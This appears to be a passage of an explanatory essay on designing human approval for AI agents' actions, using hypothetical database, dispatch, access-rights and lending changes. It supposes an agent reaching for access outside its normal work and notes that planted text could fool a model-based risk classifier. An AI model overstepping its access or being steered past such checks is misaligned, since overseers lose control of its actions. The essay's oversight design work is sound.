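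Changes that went through this system caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes. The system selects changes that already look safe, so the lower rate doesn't show that automated review is better than human review. The risk score does seem a good way to direct people's attention. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. In that example, a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

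But the score predicts incidents such as outages, and an unfair lending rule can run for years without causing one. Meta would probably still stop E, because its AI reviewer also requires every part of a change to be of a type listed as safe, such as reformatting or removing unused code. A bank that copied the risk score but not the list could let E through.

Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends separate triggers for approval instead of a ranking. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* suggests approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has chosen to control. An agent's attempt to access a system outside its normal work would count as unusual behaviour, so D would call for approval even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

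IMDA also describes how the software company Dayos sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review them. An agent handles about 60% by itself, including password resets and requests for access. An engineer has to approve its work on another 30%, and it may not handle the remaining 10%, which includes releases to live systems and changes to permissions. Like changes to permissions, access requests are about who may do what, so leaving them to the agent makes sense only if a rule already settles who is entitled to which access and the agent just applies it.

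### Approving a command, a plan or a release

The remaining questions are about how to design the approval gate. This table lists a suggested design for each one except A, which doesn't need a gate.

| Change | What the person approves | Who approves | What they see | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | The deletion command | The database's owner | The result of a test restore | Keep the old database |
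| C | One tested version of the routing | A duty manager who knows dispatch | A replay of past calls, longest delays first | Go back to the last safe routing if the current one is failing |
| D | Exact rights, with an end date | The owner of the system the agent wants to reach | Present rights, proposed rights and the task | Leave the rights alone |
| E | The rule, before release | The head of lending | Which recent applicants would gain or lose | Keep the old rule |

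To prevent irreversible harm, a person should approve the step that could cause it, since an agent following a good plan can still run a harmful command. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an approval covers one tool with one exact set of inputs and then expires, so the agent can't use it later for something else.

A principal can exercise authority more easily over a plan, because they can say what they want without reading commands. IMDA suggests letting the person edit the plan as well as accept or reject it. For example, the head of the billing department might cross out "delete the old database" and leave the rest. Accountability and respect are better served by approval of a release, because the people affected will ask why the company put the whole change into use, and nobody can answer that by defending one command.

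Approving all of these would be thorough but produce more requests. For B, the principal should approve the plan, the database's owner should approve the deletion, and software should handle the steps in between. For E, one approval of the finished rule is enough if the agent can't reach live applications before that approval. The bank risks paying for work that the head of lending rejects, but it avoids asking them about a dozen drafts.

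A company can also pre-approve routine actions. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends limiting each pre-approval to a specific command, form of input or resource, and making it easy to revoke. It advises against unlimited permissions and recommends either excluding riskier operations or reconfirming them at intervals. A permission as broad as "change any access rights" would remove the need for approval in D.

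No list of permissions will cover everything an agent might try. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a useful default in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows those on a safe list and sends anything else to a person for approval. Some of these requests will be pointless at first, but the person can add harmless actions to the safe list as they come up.

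AWS recommends sorting the actions by risk with fixed rules instead of a language model that reads the same material as the agent. An attacker could plant text in that material that causes the model to mark a dangerous request as low-risk.

### Who should approve

The person with the authority to decide may not be the best person to find mistakes. The head of lending can choose the bank's policy but may want E to succeed because it will reduce defaults. A compliance officer from another department is more likely to notice that the rule excludes most people who have recently moved to the country, but has no authority to set lending policy.

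The bank could require both the compliance officer and the head of lending to approve the rule, which protects applicants better but makes it less clear who is responsible. Or the compliance officer could write an assessment, and the head of lending could decide after reading it. The head then clearly answers for the rule, but can ignore a good objection. The second arrangement seems better for E as long as the assessment is recorded where the board can read it. For a change that somebody could use to steal money, the company should require both approvals, because a dishonest decision-maker could ignore the assessment.

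For D, the owner of the system the agent is trying to reach should decide. The developer who assigned the task wants it finished and has little reason to protect another team's data.

Ghanem proposes a way to measure how independent a checker is. It compares how often the checker misses the agent's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes that someone else planted:

ρ = (share of the agent's mistakes missed) ÷ (share of planted mistakes missed)

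A ratio ρ of 1 suggests independence, and a higher ratio means the checker tends to fail where the agent does. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes contain a mistake, and a reviewer misses 20% of planted mistakes. The company might expect 1% of changes to be faulty and pass review. If the reviewer misses 60% of the agent's own mistakes, ρ is 3, and 3% of changes are faulty and pass review.

Using a model from a different company may not solve this, because many models were trained on the same public code. Ghanem cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining five models' programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent programs would have given. For some mistakes, an ordinary testing tool is a more independent check than a second AI model, but it can't check whether a lending rule is fair.

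Human reviewers can lose their independence too. Ghanem predicts that they will miss more of the agent's mistakes if they see its verdict before forming their own. Nobody has tested this directly with agents, but a company could do so cheaply by planting mistakes and varying whether reviewers see the agent's verdict before or after they reach their own.

### What to show the approver

IMDA recommends short, clear requests that state the risk and may include a confidence score. Ghanem wants approvers to record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. These conflict, because opening a request with "95% confident this is safe" can influence the approver's judgement before they record it. A company can show the approver the facts first, ask for a provisional answer, and then show the agent's reasons and confidence. This takes longer, so it makes sense for B and E but not for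 an urgent version of C.

Where possible, the facts should come from a source other than the agent. For B, the backup system can report when someone last restored a copy and how many records that copy contained. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* includes a preview of the command's effects in each request, which here would show how many records the agent is about to delete and from which database. For D, the request should show the current and proposed rights side by side, so that the approver can see that a change meant to "fix the sales report" would give permission to edit payroll.

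For E, the bank can run the old and new rules on last year's applications. Suppose there were 10,000, and the new rule refuses 300 people whom the old one accepted and accepts 500 whom the old one refused. The new rule accepts 200 more people overall, but the head of lending should also see who the 300 are, because nearly all of them may live in the same two districts. Software can produce the comparison, but a person has to decide whether the bank could justify the new rule to the people in those districts.

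AWS recommends storing the agent's reasoning and sources where the approver can open them, with the main points at the top. This also helps with accountability, because investigators can later see what the approver could have read. For high-risk decisions, IMDA suggests requiring the approver to write a justification.

### When nobody replies

AWS and IMDA both recommend blocking an action by default if no approver responds. This is right for B, D and E, where waiting usually means a slow database, a late report or another day under the old lending rule. If the bank discovers that the old rule is unlawful, it can stop automatic refusals and have staff decide applications until someone approves a new rule.

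Blocking is more dangerous for C. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents in large companies, lets the organisation choose whether software cancels or holds a request when the time for approval runs out. Its examples of actions that need approval include restarting a safety-critical industrial process, which would stay stopped under either choice. That may be safest for a chemical plant, but not for an emergency telephone line.

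For decisions that can't wait, Ghanem relies on rules set in advance. These rules may cover only actions that the organisation can reverse quickly enough, and people check a sample of those actions afterwards. The agent can't take an urgent action that falls outside these limits.

A dispatch centre could let the agent return to the last routing version that worked, or hand calls to staff for manual dispatch, without asking anyone. The agent would still need approval to install routing that nobody has used before. This rule is less safe in the rare case where the agent has a good new fix, every older version is faulty and no approver answers. But it prevents an agent that has misunderstood the emergency from sending ambulances using untested routing. If the centre has too few staff to dispatch by hand, or has seen the agent's fixes work many times, it might reasonably let the agent do more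 without approval.

A second person on call makes it less likely that an urgent request goes unanswered. If one approver answers within five minutes 90% of the time, about 20 of 200 urgent requests a year will go unanswered in that time. With a second approver who is just as reliable and whose absences are unrelated, about two will. More will go unanswered if both approvers depend on the telephone network that the agent is trying to repair.

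An agent may also need extra access in an emergency. The company can prepare access rights that only a person can activate and that expire after an hour. Some outages will last longer because the agent must wait for that person, but the agent can't get more access just by declaring an emergency.

### When staged release can replace approval

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users first and reverses it automatically if something goes wrong. Ghanem would let an agent release its own security fix this way without approval if there are fixed tests and automatic rollback. The method suits changes whose faults do little damage before the rollback and quickly show up in something the software can measure. For example, if a new version of a shop's search page crashes for 1% of visitors, the shop can withdraw it within a minute and lose only a few sales.

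Rollback software can also get stuck in a loop, with the agent repeatedly trying a new fix and reversing it. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the agent has to stop and hand the problem to a person after repeated failures, or when a change doesn't ease the fault that prompted it.

Staged release is a poor substitute for approval of C. Suppose a dispatch centre takes 500 calls a day and tries new routing on 1% of them, or five calls. If the routing badly delays one call in 100, there is about a 95% chance that no bad delay will occur on the first day. The centre would need to route 299 calls this way, which would take about 60 days, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one bad delay, and that delay could kill someone.

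Replaying last year's 182,500 calls on a computer would reveal about 1,800 such delays without putting anyone in danger. It wouldn't show how crews react to unfamiliar instructions, so a cautious start is still sensible after the duty manager approves the change.

For D, a gradual release could limit which data the agent can reach at first, but the question of whether it should have access at all would remain. For B, keeping the old database for a month works like a staged release, and approval can wait until the final deletion.

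Automatic rollback is poorly suited to E, even though the bank can restore the one line of code in seconds. Borrowers may take a year or more to default, so the software would not detect a rise in defaults in time. It could monitor the refusal rate instead, but that rate can stay the same while the bank refuses the wrong people. By the time the bank restores the old rule, the people it refused may already have lost the homes they were trying to buy.
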